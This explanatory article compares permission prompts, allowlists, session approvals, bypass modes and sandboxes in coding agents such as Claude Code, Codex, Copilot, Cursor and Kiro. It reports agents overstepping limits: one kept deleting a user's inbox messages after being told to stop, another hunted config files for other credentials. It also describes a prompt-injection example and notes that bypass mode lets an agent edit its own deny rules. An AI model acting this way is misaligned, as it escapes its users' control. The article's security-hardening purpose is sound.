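# Allowlists, session approvals and auto-approve modes in coding and computer-use agents

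## When does an agent stop to ask, and what can the user answer?

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it act over many steps, such as by changing files, running commands, clicking through web pages or sending mail from a connected account. Some of these actions do damage that is hard to undo, so agent products can stop before an action and wait for a person to allow or refuse it. Because the stops are a nuisance, these products also let users approve kinds of action in advance, hand the decision to a second model, or switch the questions off.

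The arrangements are easiest to see in coding agents, which work on a programmer's files. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, which runs in a terminal as Copilot CLI and inside Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code).

The model in a coding or computer-use agent acts only by writing requests, known as tool calls, which the surrounding software carries out. Each call names one action and its details. The software returns the result, and the model uses it to choose its next action. Permission systems operate after the model makes a request and before the software carries it out. Anthropic explains the cycle with an instruction to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model requests a test run and gets back three failures. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and finishes with a line of text once they pass. Larger jobs can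 take dozens of calls.

### One task, five tool calls

A slightly longer version of that task shows when the agent stops to ask. The agent reads the file, edits it, and runs the tests with `npm test`. The tests fail again because a package (a bundle of other people's code) is missing, so the agent downloads it with `npm install`. Then it uses `git push` to send the finished change to the project's shared copy on a server.

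| Tool call | Claude Code in Manual mode | Codex on its default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Read auth.ts | Runs | Runs |
| Edit auth.ts | Asks | Runs |
| `npm test` | Asks | Runs |
| `npm install` | Asks | Asks |
| `git push` | Asks | Asks |

In manual mode, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines it, the agent stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so one small repair takes four questions. Codex would ask two under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but stops when a command needs the network, as the repair's last two commands do.

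An agent may ask before running even a routine command like `npm test`, because it runs the command through the shell, the program that takes typed commands, and the shell accepts any command. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* points out that a shell command can do anything the user's own account can, including delete files and push code. Claude Code therefore runs a fixed list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking, and asks before running most others.

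The four pauses also guard against very different losses. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit. Anthropic warns that it has no such snapshot for databases, deployments or other remote systems. A push changes a remote system, yet the user gets the same sort of question about it as about an edit.

Not every user sees these pauses. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions. Users who want Manual mode have to choose it. Copilot sessions in VS Code start with manual permissions unless someone has changed the setting. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that even with manual permissions, some calls run without asking the user because a rule or an earlier approval already covers them.

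### What the user can answer

An agent stops to ask by showing a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` shows the command, a short description of its purpose and up to four options. The user can approve this one run, approve it and not be asked again about commands that match `npm test *`, approve it and switch the session to auto mode (not offered on every prompt), or refuse. Other products word their menus differently, but the usual answers are allow once, allow for this session, always allow, and refuse.

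Allowing once covers a single call. If the agent runs the tests again two minutes later, the question comes back.

A session approval covers similar actions until the current session ends, but how similar they must be varies widely between products. In GitHub's example, Copilot CLI asks to run `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file. If the user approves the tool for the rest of the session, Copilot CLI can run any later `rm` command without asking, including one that empties the whole folder. *SkillGuard* (2026), a research design for controlling add-on skills, limits session approvals more tightly. Choosing "Allow this session" stores a grant with the same limits as the original policy entry, which prevents repeat questions without expanding what the skill may access.

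How long an "Always allow" approval lasts and where it applies depend on the product and the type of action, so a user who moves between products can easily misjudge how long an approval will last. For a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file at the root of the project and applies it to every later session there. Approval for a file edit ends with the session, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Copilot CLI limits a saved shell approval to one project but applies a saved web domain to all sessions, regardless of project. In VS Code, a Copilot user's "Always Allow" remains in effect after a restart and applies to future sessions on the same machine, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

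Refusing blocks one call. The model receives a rejection in place of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot go on. In Claude Code, the user can attach a reason, which goes to the model; a "no" without a reason in the main conversation stops the turn. Neither Claude Code's menu nor Copilot CLI's standard menu offers "never". A user who refuses `npm install` to keep outside code out of the project has refused only that command, and the agent may next propose to fetch the same package another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, recommends that tools separate rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach.

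### Prompt, rule, mode and sandbox

People often confuse four controls when they talk about "permissions". The prompt, one of the four, is a question about a single action, and it ends once the user answers.

A stored rule stays in force after the permission prompt closes. Allow rules let every matching action run without a prompt, ask rules require a prompt, and deny rules block the action. The allow rules in force make up the allowlist. The software checks all three kinds of rule, and the model has no control over them, whereas an instruction typed into the chat affects only what the model attempts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

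A permission mode is a session-wide setting that determines which kinds of action need a prompt. Claude Code has six. `acceptEdits` allows file edits and common file commands without a prompt, which would reduce the questions in the worked task from four to three. `bypassPermissions` allows nearly everything, with neither a prompt nor a reviewer. Here, "bypass mode" means any setting of this type, from any company. Rules and modes combine, so a deny rule against `git push` still blocks a matching command in `bypassPermissions`.

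The sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach, regardless of what anyone has approved. OpenAI makes this distinction for Codex, where the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do and the approval policy determines when it must ask.

When a user approves `npm test`, the command runs whatever the project's test script contains, which may include code the agent wrote a minute earlier. The approval prompt can't restrict what that code does once it is running, but a sandbox can, since Anthropic describes its limits as applying to both the command and the processes it starts. In Claude Code, however, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file and web tools work outside it.

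People confuse sandboxes with approval prompts partly because products use the sandbox to reduce prompts. Codex can run tests without asking because the operating system confines them, and Claude Code offers an option that works on the same principle. The two controls are still separate. A VS Code user who chooses "Allow all" sees no prompts, but an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands. In Manual mode with no sandbox, the user gets prompts, but approved commands run without sandbox restrictions.

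### The unasked set

A little notation makes the logic plain. Let *P* be the set of actions the product permits anyway in the current mode, *R* the set that stored allow rules cover, and *S* the set that session approvals cover. In Manual mode, leaving ask and deny rules aside, a proposed action *a* runs unasked if

*a* ∈ *P* ∪ *R* ∪ *S*

and otherwise the user gets a prompt. Anthropic describes this step of Claude Code's procedure in much the same terms: a call goes ahead if an allow rule matches it or if the tool approves such calls on its own, as with a file read inside the project.

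Ask and deny rules remove actions from that set. In Claude Code they take precedence over allow rules, so the unasked set is *P* ∪ *R* ∪ *S* minus whatever an ask or deny rule matches. VS Code's Copilot sessions may instead let a read-only or sandboxed command run before checking the user's rule that it needs approval. Changing the mode changes *P*, which includes almost everything in bypass mode. Under automatic review, the general name for arrangements like Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides many cases that would otherwise reach the user.

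*C*(*a*) is the set of actions that the chosen option covers. Allowing once or refusing changes none of the existing sets. A session approval adds the actions in *C*(*a*) to *S*, which is emptied when the session ends. Where the product saves "Always allow" permanently, choosing it adds those actions to *R*, which remains after the session ends.

*C*(*a*) is usually larger than the one action on the screen. The option for `npm test *`, for example, covers that command with any arguments after it, though the exact matching depends on each product's rule syntax. No answer in the usual menu makes *R* smaller, so it can only grow until someone opens the settings and deletes a rule. If the programmer picks the permanent option for `npm test` on Monday and for the exact form of `npm install` on Wednesday, the same repair the following week brings two questions instead of four. The rules will also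 keep applying to tasks the programmer did not have in mind on either day. Salerno and colleagues advise against reading repeated approvals as stable preferences, partly because they may reflect tiredness. A permanent allow rule comes close to treating a single approval as a stable preference.

### Why an action may be harmful

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

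The first is overreach, where the agent does more than the user asked for or authorised, often to help. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one case from the company's internal incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Overreach is hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. In the worked task, pushing the fix would be overreach if the user had asked the agent only to make it.

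An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action affects, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or another person's branch for its own. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest-matching name, which might have belonged to someone else.

Prompt injection is text planted in a file, web page or message to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. For example, the package from the fourth tool call could contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Unlike overreach, prompt injection requires an attacker. Yan bases an experiment on this difference. In AgentDojo, an earlier test suite, an outside attacker introduced the unwanted actions, whereas Yan's simulated agent goes beyond the request on its own.

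The last case is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it tests each model for this but did not see it in practice. That statement dates from the period of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models have come out since, so it is weak evidence about the agents people run now.

Blocking the action works against all four, and the user doesn't need to know which one is the cause. But the user does need to recognise that there is something to block. `git push` looks the same on the screen whether the change being pushed is a clean fix or contains a stolen password, so a user who looks only at the command will allow both.

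### What a prompt costs

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's manual prompts, so Claude Code interrupts them roughly thirteen times for actions they approve for each time they object. The figure does not measure how many of the accepted actions were harmless or how many of the refusals prevented real damage.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too many permissions. With agents, this effect is called approval fatigue. The paper adds that granting permissions automatically avoids the prompts but reduces transparency and control. An extra prompt can therefore make users less careful with the others, but removing one also removes a chance to stop an action. How much that chance matters depends on the action. Removing the prompt for the edit to auth.ts loses little, because the user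 can still inspect and reverse the change. The prompt for `git push` is the last chance to stop the change before it leaves the user's machine.

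## How do allowlists and session approvals decide what runs unasked?

Whether the user sees that last question about `git push` depends on rules already in place when the agent proposes the command. Vendors ship some rules, administrators and colleagues write others, and users add more when they choose "don't ask again" in a prompt.

### The parts of a rule

When a Claude Code user permanently approves `npm test`, the software adds `Bash(npm test *)` to a list headed "allow". In a rule, `Bash` names the tool that runs shell commands. The parentheses hold the pattern, and the asterisk stands for any further text. The list a rule is in determines its effect, while the file that holds the list determines how long the rule lasts and which sessions it covers. Cursor's *Permissions* describes a very similar notation for the command-line version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

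| Action | Rule in Claude Code | Rule in Cursor's command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command | `Bash(git log *)` | `Shell(git)` |
| Read a file | `Read(./.env)` | `Read(.env*)` |
| Change a file | `Edit(/docs/**)` | `Write(src/**)` |
| Fetch a web page | `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | `WebFetch(*.example.com)` |
| Use a connected service | `mcp__github__get_*` | `Mcp(datadog:*)` |

The "mcp" in the last row stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The Claude Code rule in that row covers all of the "github" service's tools whose names start with "get_".

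Small differences in how a rule is written can change how much it covers. `Bash(ls *)` covers the file-listing command `ls`, but `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers the unrelated program `lsof`. `Bash(git log *)` covers only the command that shows a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` covers every git command, including pushes. Anthropic advises users to put the asterisk after the subcommand, which is `log` in this example. A web rule for example.com does not cover api.example.com.

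In OpenAI's *Rules*, a Codex pattern is a list of whole words, such as `gh`, `pr`, `view`, and a command matches only if it starts with exactly those words in that order. Whoever writes the rule can attach sample commands that should and should not match. Codex checks these when it loads the rules file, so a mistaken pattern shows up before it takes effect.

The same word can also have different effects in different products. VS Code's terminal rules have only two values, true and false, and Microsoft warns that false requires approval but does not block the command. A user who sets `rm` to false gets a prompt for each deletion and may still approve it when tired. In Codex, an allow rule lets the command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, denying the whole Bash tool hides the shell from the model, whereas denying `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available and blocks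 only matching calls.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, adds an effect called "evaluate", which sends the action to a second model. Kiro's *Permissions* also gives the most detailed account of who can set a rule, listing six sources: fixed rules from the vendor, the organisation's policy, the user's file, a file for the current project, a particular agent's profile, and answers the user gave earlier in the session.

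Rules can decide most of an agent's actions. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that rules decided around 70% of actions during one week of internal use, and the remaining roughly 30% went to the second model. But the feature has built-in allow rules for reading and editing project files and for read-only commands. The 70% figure therefore includes both the vendor's rules and the users', so it doesn't show how much users had approved themselves.

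### Why deny rules come first

Several rules can match the same action and disagree about it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Codex and Kiro reach the same results by picking the strictest effect. If *M*(*a*) is the set of rules that match an action *a*, then

effect(*a*) = the strictest effect of any rule in *M*(*a*), where deny > ask > allow

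and if no rule matches, the permission mode decides.

Claude Code doesn't give more specific rules priority. If one rule denies `aws *` (every command to Amazon's cloud service) and another allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to list the files. That can be annoying, but if the more specific rule won, an approval that someone gave in March and forgot would override a broader ban they wrote in June. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny in its catalogue of mistakes in the software around a model. Joshi built one such program and manually tested ten others.

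Taking the strictest effect also means that the result does not depend on the order in which the software reads its files, so user, project and organisation rules can be combined without a tie-break. Adding a deny rule can only shrink the set of actions that run unasked. To check whether a ban holds, a person can look for it in the deny lists and ignore the allow rules.

The drawback is that an allow rule can never make an exception to a ban. The user has to write the ban more narrowly or use a product whose rules can include exceptions. In Kiro, for example, a rule can allow `npm *` but exclude `npm publish*`, and the other rules then apply to publishing commands.

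Docker evaluates the rules for its agents in the order deny, allow, ask, so a broad allow rule overrides any ask rule that covers the same action. Claude Code evaluates ask rules before allow rules, so a user who moves the same rules from Claude Code to Docker could see fewer prompts.

A deny rule does not always block a call. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes "mods", add-ons whose code runs inside Claude Code. On an individual's machine with no managed settings, a mod that takes part in permission checks can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Soldani advises treating an installed mod as part of the permission system. Joshi requires refusals to come before everything else, but Joshi's own program did not meet this requirement, which suggests that it is harder to implement than to state.

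A session approval works as a temporary allow rule. Kiro keeps it in memory and ranks it with the other rules, so a deny from any source still overrides it. When VS Code consults its terminal rules, a rule that requires approval also overrides a session approval.

### A worked allowlist

Suppose the programmer from the earlier repair uses Claude Code in Manual mode, with the sandbox off and three rules:

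- allow `Bash(npm test *)`
- ask `Bash(git push *)`
- deny `Bash(npm publish *)`, which would release the project as a public package

The last column of the table shows what happens after the programmer adds one broad allow rule, `Bash(python:*)`. The ending `:*` means the same as a space followed by an asterisk.

| Command | With three rules | With `Bash(python:*)` added |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Runs | Runs |
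| `npm test` | Runs | Runs |
| `npm install` | Asks | Asks |
| `git push` | Asks | Asks |
| `npm test && git push` | Asks | Asks |
| `npm publish` | Refused | Refused |
| `python tools/report.py` | Asks | **Runs** |

None of the programmer's rules covers `git status`, but it runs without approval because it is on Claude Code's fixed list of read-only commands. According to Anthropic, users cannot edit that list, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command on it. No rule matches `npm install` either, and Claude Code asks before running it because the session is in Manual mode.

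The ask rule for `git push` keeps the prompt in place if the programmer later allows `git *` or switches to bypass mode. Until then, Manual mode would ask about a push even without the rule.

Claude Code splits a line that joins several commands, such as `npm test && git push`, and checks each part. The line can run unasked only if every part is allowed, and a single part that matches an ask or deny rule stops it. If the user permanently approves such a line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

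When a command is too complicated to split reliably, Claude Code asks the user. Kiro blocks most such commands and has the agent rewrite them in a simpler form, so that nobody has to approve something the software could not check. According to Joshi, approving and refusing commands require different ways of reading them, because no single method can be both exact and broad enough. The software must know exactly what the shell will do before it approves a command, but it can refuse one just because something might be dangerous.

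### Why a rule for Python permits almost everything

The new rule is by far the widest of the four, although it changed only one row of the table. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it finds in a file, and `Bash(python:*)` approves the interpreter's name followed by any text. The command's effect depends on the contents of `report.py`, which the rule does not check.

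A Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs, with all the rights of the user's account. The programmer's deny rule still blocks `npm publish` when the agent proposes that command, but the programmer can no longer tell from the rule what can happen on the machine, because the rules apply to the command line and not to the program it starts. Without a sandbox to limit that program, `Bash(python:*)` permits almost everything. Claude Code sets aside allow rules like this one when automatic review is on.

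The rule `Bash(black src)` has no asterisk, so it matches only that exact command, which runs Black, a program that tidies the layout of Python code, on the `src` folder. In ordinary use, the worst it can do is reformat files the programmer wanted left alone. The programmer can restore them from the project's version history if they were saved there beforehand.

Even a rule that matches only one command can grant broad permission. Anthropic includes `Bash(npm run lint)` in a sample settings file, and what that command runs depends on the project's own configuration, as with `npm test`. Users can tell from the pattern how many commands a rule matches, but they have to know the program to judge how much each command can do.

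Programs that launch other programs raise the same problem as interpreters. For these, Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, naming both the launcher and the command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

Vendors' own examples are often much wider than that advice. The sample list in Cursor's *permissions.json reference* pre-approves every command that starts with `git`, `npm`, `yarn`, `pnpm`, `cargo` or `make`. A sample file from Kiro allows `git *`, `npm *` and `npx *` in all of a user's projects. Kiro's command-line prompt also offers narrower rules. When it asks about `git stash pop`, the user can save a rule for that exact command, for `git stash *` or for `git *`, and Kiro recommends the narrowest one that covers what the user repeats. For commands that start with `sudo`, which runs them with administrator rights, Kiro does not offer the two wider choices.

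Matching on command text has proved an unreliable security boundary, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Cursor all caution users against treating their rules as one.

### What "don't ask again" saves

All five products in the next table let a user approve an action permanently from a prompt, but they differ in what they save and where. The Codex entries are based on OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, when the company still called its rules experimental.

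| Product | What it stores | Where | How long it lasts | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command pattern or web domain | A settings file at the project's root | Later sessions in that project | `/permissions`, or edit the file |
| Codex | The opening words of a command | The user's own rules file, `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` | Later runs in any project | Edit the file and restart |
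| Cursor's editor | An entry in an allowlist | Cursor's settings | Until the user removes it | Edit the list in settings |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | A command or its opening words, a web host, a file or a folder | User settings, for commands and hosts on the user's machine | Later sessions, including after a restart | "Manage Tool Approval" for one, "Reset Tool Confirmations" for all |
| Kiro | A pattern the user can edit | A rules file for one project or for all | Until the user removes it | Edit the file |

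Where an agent stores an approval affects which projects it covers. `npm run build` runs whatever the current project defines as "build". Claude Code keeps the approval for this command with the project in which the user gave it. Codex and VS Code save it in a user-level file or setting, so it also covers a project that the user later downloads from a stranger, where "build" may do something else. Kiro asks the user to choose whether the approval covers this project, all projects or this session.

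None of the five companies documents an expiry date for permanent approvals, and users have to remember that an approval exists to revoke it. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it came from. If the user deletes a rule while the agent is working, the change applies from the next tool call. VS Code can clear all saved approvals with one command, which helps users who no longer remember what they approved.

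In Cursor, an allowlist defined in a `permissions.json` file replaces the matching one in Cursor's settings, so approvals the user saved earlier stop working. The "Add to allowlist" button also disappears.

Joshi argues that a prompt should show what a permanent approval will cover before the software saves it. Joshi also argues that "always allow" should count as "allow once" on a phone, where the full text may not fit. Claude Code follows the first recommendation by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve only the one action. When Kiro can't verify that a saved rule would work for the command, it hides its permanent choices and explains why.

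Kiro's menu also has an "Always deny" option, a permanent refusal that Claude Code's menu lacks. A programmer who wants no outside packages can use it to refuse `npm install *` once and won't be asked again.

### Project files that try to loosen the rules

A project can include its own settings file, which teams use to share rules. Projects the user downloads can include one too, so a stranger can propose allow rules for the user's machine.

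Joshi describes three ways to handle permission rules from several sources. The software can merge them all, which is simple but lets a project's own files grant it permissions. It can accept looser rules only from the user's own files, which is safer but less convenient. Or it can accept looser rules from a project once the user says they trust the folder.

Before Claude Code applies a project's allow rules, it shows a dialog that lists them and asks whether the user trusts the folder. The project's deny and ask rules apply at once, because they can only restrict the agent. When no user is present to answer the dialog, Claude Code skips the allow rules of any folder that nobody has trusted. According to Soldani, a project's settings also cannot start a session in auto mode or bypass mode. Codex also loads a project's rules only after the user has trusted the project's configuration.

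Kiro keeps even its project-specific rules outside the project folder, so a downloaded project comes with none. Until the user trusts the folder, Kiro also asks before every shell command, even those the user's saved rules allow. This is stricter than Claude Code's approach and prevents the `npm run build` problem, where a command approved in a familiar project runs unasked in an unfamiliar one.

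Cursor combines the command allowlists from the user's file and the project's file, and it encourages teams to commit the project file so that colleagues inherit the rules. It describes no step where the user confirms that they trust the project before the combined list takes effect. This is convenient for a team's own project, but with a stranger's project the allowlist may contain entries the user has never seen.

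A user who trusts a folder just so they can get on with the work accepts all of its allow rules at once. The dialog lists these rules, but it is another prompt to read.

### Rules that an organisation fixes

Administrators can set rules that users cannot loosen. In Claude Code, these "managed settings" override every other settings file and any option the user types at launch. One managed setting makes the organisation's file the only source of permission rules, so users cannot add their own allow rules.

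According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, team settings take precedence over individual and project settings, and users and projects cannot add to an allowlist that administrators define. Codex lets administrators impose restrictive rules. In VS Code, an organisation can require manual approval for particular tools or make a permission level unavailable. VS Code also runs Claude and Codex agents, but disables both when an organisation's managed Copilot settings apply.

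Kiro's administrators can write only ask and deny rules. Kiro rejects any policy that contains "allow", so an organisation can restrict what users permit but can't approve anything on their behalf. This prevents an administrator from accidentally switching off a prompt for the whole company, but the organisation also can't reduce prompts with a vetted list of safe commands, as it could in Cursor.

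A mistake in a deny rule can stop it from working. Kiro rejects the whole policy if it contains an unrecognised field, such as "effct" for "effect", and then denies every tool call until someone fixes the file. The agent is useless in the meantime, but the mistake is hard to miss. Claude Code is less strict, so some mistakes are harder to notice. For example, it accepts a rule that denies `Grep(docs/**)`, but the rule does not stop the agent from searching that folder; the form that works is `Read(docs/**)`. Soldani's checklist includes testing that the deny rules on sensitive files actually block access.

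## What happens when a user turns confirmations off?

Each rule covers one pattern of command. A programmer who is tired of prompts can instead change the permission mode, which determines what happens to every action that no rule covers. A mode can avoid prompts by either running those actions or refusing them. Vendors give these two kinds of mode confusingly similar names.

### Claude Code's six modes

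The table shows how each mode handles the repair to auth.ts for a user who has written no rules and has auto mode available. "Reviewed" means a second model allows or blocks the call.

| Tool call | `plan` | Manual | `acceptEdits` | `auto` | `bypassPermissions` | `dontAsk` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read auth.ts | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit auth.ts | Waits for approval of the plan | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs | Refused |
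| `npm test` | Reviewed | Asks | Asks | Reviewed | Runs | Refused |
| `npm install` | Reviewed | Asks | Asks | Reviewed | Runs | Refused |
| `git push` | Reviewed | Asks | Asks | Reviewed | Runs | Refused |

In `plan` mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and Claude Code normally blocks its edits until the user approves. This single approval covers the whole job and also sets the mode for the work that follows. According to Anthropic, the approval menu offers to continue in auto mode or return to Manual. If the user started the session with bypass mode available, the menu offers bypass mode instead of auto mode. Choosing bypass mode comes very close to giving the agent blanket permission to carry out the plan by any method. Soldani warns that approving a plan does not in itself give that permission.

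In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code can delete project files as well as edit them without asking, because the mode also allows `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv`, `cp` and `sed` inside the working directory. Anthropic suggests this mode for people who would rather review changes afterwards, for example with `git diff`. Reviewing afterwards works well for edits but less well for deletions. Claude Code's snapshots don't track a file that only shell commands have changed, as Soldani points out, and git can't restore a file that was never committed.

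In auto mode, the user has almost no prompts to answer. Reads and edits in the project run directly, and the second model decides whether to allow most other actions. Commands that match an ask rule still prompt the user.

### Why `dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions` are near opposites

In `dontAsk`, Claude Code runs roughly the same actions it would run without a prompt in Manual mode and refuses everything else. In `bypassPermissions`, it runs nearly everything.

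| Proposed action | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|
| A command that changes something and matches no rule | Refused | Runs |
| A command that matches an allow rule | Runs | Runs, with or without the rule |
| A command that matches an ask rule | Refused | Asks |
| A command that matches a deny rule | Refused | Refused |
| A write to the project's `.git` folder | Refused | Runs |
| `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the home folder | Refused | Asks |

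Anthropic intends `dontAsk` for automated test servers and scripts, where nobody is present to answer. Its example permits only `npm test` and file reads. Someone who chooses `dontAsk` by mistake gets an agent that can't do much, while the opposite mistake gives an unattended agent most of the powers of the user's account.

Soldani notes that manual mode also denies any call that would need approval when Claude Code runs non-interactively (`claude -p`), since nobody is there to approve it. Someone whose script hits these denials may switch to bypass mode to finish the job, although a few allow rules would be enough.

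### What bypass mode still stops

The strongest checks left in bypass mode are rules the user has to set up beforehand. Deny rules still block actions, and ask rules still prompt for approval. Claude Code also still prompts for approval to use a connected service's tools if the organisation requires it and that setting reaches the session.

As one built-in check, Claude Code asks for confirmation before running an `rm` or `rmdir` command aimed at the root of the disk, a top-level folder such as `/usr`, the home folder, the project folder, or any folder above the project folder. It also asks before running `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, because if the variable is empty, the command deletes everything from the root down.

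Anthropic describes the check as a guard against errors by the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error, in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` without marking the character as literal text. In the shell, a bare `~` means the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that instead. But the check covers only two commands, and a Python program can delete the same files with `os.remove`. According to Anthropic, users can now turn off the check's prompt in bypass mode too.

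Bypass mode also lets the agent write to files that Claude Code otherwise protects. These include `.git`, which holds the project's history; startup files such as `.bashrc`, which the shell runs when it opens; and most of `.claude`, which holds the agent's configuration, including the project's permission rules. In the other modes, Claude Code normally prompts the user before such a write, has it reviewed, or refuses it. In bypass mode, the agent can edit the file that lists its own deny rules.

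When a session in bypass mode starts helper agents, they also run in bypass mode, and Soldani notes that a helper's own permission setting cannot override this. If the user closes the terminal and later resumes the session from the terminal, bypass mode stays off unless the user enables it again.

### Full Access, trust-all and "YOLO mode"

Full Access, Codex's closest equivalent to Claude Code's bypass mode, removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines it as the combination of `danger-full-access` for the sandbox and `never` for approvals. Turning on bypass mode in Claude Code does not change the sandbox setting.

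Codex has separate settings for approvals and sandboxing, so a user can turn off confirmations and keep the sandbox. With approvals set to `never` and the usual sandbox in place, the agent works inside the project folder and uses only what it can reach there. This resembles `dontAsk`, except that the sandbox sets the limit instead of a list of commands. Full Access also changes the default for web search, which is unrelated to approvals. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that web searches normally use a stored index and switch to live pages under Full Access, which exposes the agent to more prompt injection while nobody is checking its actions.

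Kiro has two versions of the setting. In its command-line chat, `/tools trust-all` lets every tool run without confirmation, and `/tools reset` restores the defaults. The `allow-all` preset in its newer permission system still enforces deny rules, blocks all writes to Kiro's own permission files, and generally requires confirmation before a write to `.git` or `.vscode`. Unlike an agent in Claude Code's bypass mode, one under `allow-all` therefore can't loosen its own rules by editing its permission files.

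The user may not have chosen `allow-all`, because any program that opens a Kiro session, such as an editor extension or a code-review bot, can request the preset. Kiro warns that a session's active rules can include entries the user never wrote. Kiro's web version approves every action by default because the agent works on an isolated machine in the cloud.

In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Cursor's built-in file tools write inside and outside the project without asking, limited only by a blocklist that the researchers call best-effort. An ordinary Cursor session therefore restricts edits less than `acceptEdits` does. Google's Gemini CLI asks before writing project files and blocks its built-in tools from working outside the project. Neither policy covers shell commands, which can often reach the same files. Users of several products call the setting that removes all remaining confirmation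 prompts "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". OpenAI has made `--yolo` an official alias in Codex.

### How vendors discourage bypass mode

The official flag names are meant to make users hesitate. Claude Code's flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. In Codex, `--yolo` is short for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which OpenAI labels "not recommended".

A friendlier flag name can also mislead by suggesting that the agent has more freedom than it does. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the removal of one such flag, Codex's `--full-auto`, which kept the agent inside the project sandbox. The help text never listed the flag, yet many scripts relied on it as the easiest way to run the agent unattended. OpenAI's replacement for such runs requires the user to specify the sandbox setting.

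Claude Code puts several obstacles in the way:

- The user must enable bypass mode when starting the session, and asking for it in the chat has no effect.
- A warning dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without checks, and Claude Code exits if the user declines.
- On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start in bypass mode with administrator rights, except inside a recognised sandbox.
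- If a project's own settings file asks for bypass mode, the session starts in Manual.
- An administrator can remove the mode with a managed setting, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, that users cannot override.

Auto mode adds a less obvious barrier. By default, its reviewer blocks an agent that tries to start another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

OpenAI's desktop app leaves Full access out of the permissions menu until the user enables it in the settings. Enabling it only adds the option to the menu and does not select it, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. A warning beside the setting mentions data loss and leaks, and an organisation can make the mode unavailable. Kiro's command-line agent also shows a warning, which the user must acknowledge, according to Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*.

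Most of this friction comes at the start. Claude Code saves the user's answer to its warning dialog and never shows the dialog again, and a user can make bypass mode the default for every terminal session on the machine. Once bypass mode is available in a session, it comes just before auto mode in the Shift+Tab sequence, so a user switching to auto mode passes through bypass mode first. A user who monitors the session from a phone gets no warning either, because the session never reports bypass mode to Anthropic's app.

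Warnings also do nothing when no person starts the agent. Claude Code shows no dialog in non-interactive runs, and malware has used agents' no-confirmation settings.

The vendors' advice is mostly about where to use the mode. Anthropic recommends isolated containers or virtual machines. Kiro's *Security considerations* says not to use it on production systems or with sensitive data. It also tells users to back up first, turn trust-all on for one task, and reset it straight afterwards. Kiro warns, for example, that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" (rented servers in Amazon's cloud) could lead the agent to shut down servers that are in use.

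Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer automatic review as a substitute. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the earlier choice in Codex as one between frequent approvals and a Full Access mode that removed friction by removing oversight. Anthropic recommended isolated environments for its version when it introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but its later documentation lists no isolation requirement and treats a sandbox as an extra layer of protection.

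### What a sandbox can still protect

When nobody approves individual actions, the sandbox may be the only limit left. If the programmer sets Codex to never ask for approval and keeps its default sandbox, the agent can edit `auth.ts` and run the tests. It can't change files on the desktop, and neither `npm install` nor `git push` can reach the network. Codex also makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so an agent that ruins the source files can't also destroy the history the programmer would use to restore them.

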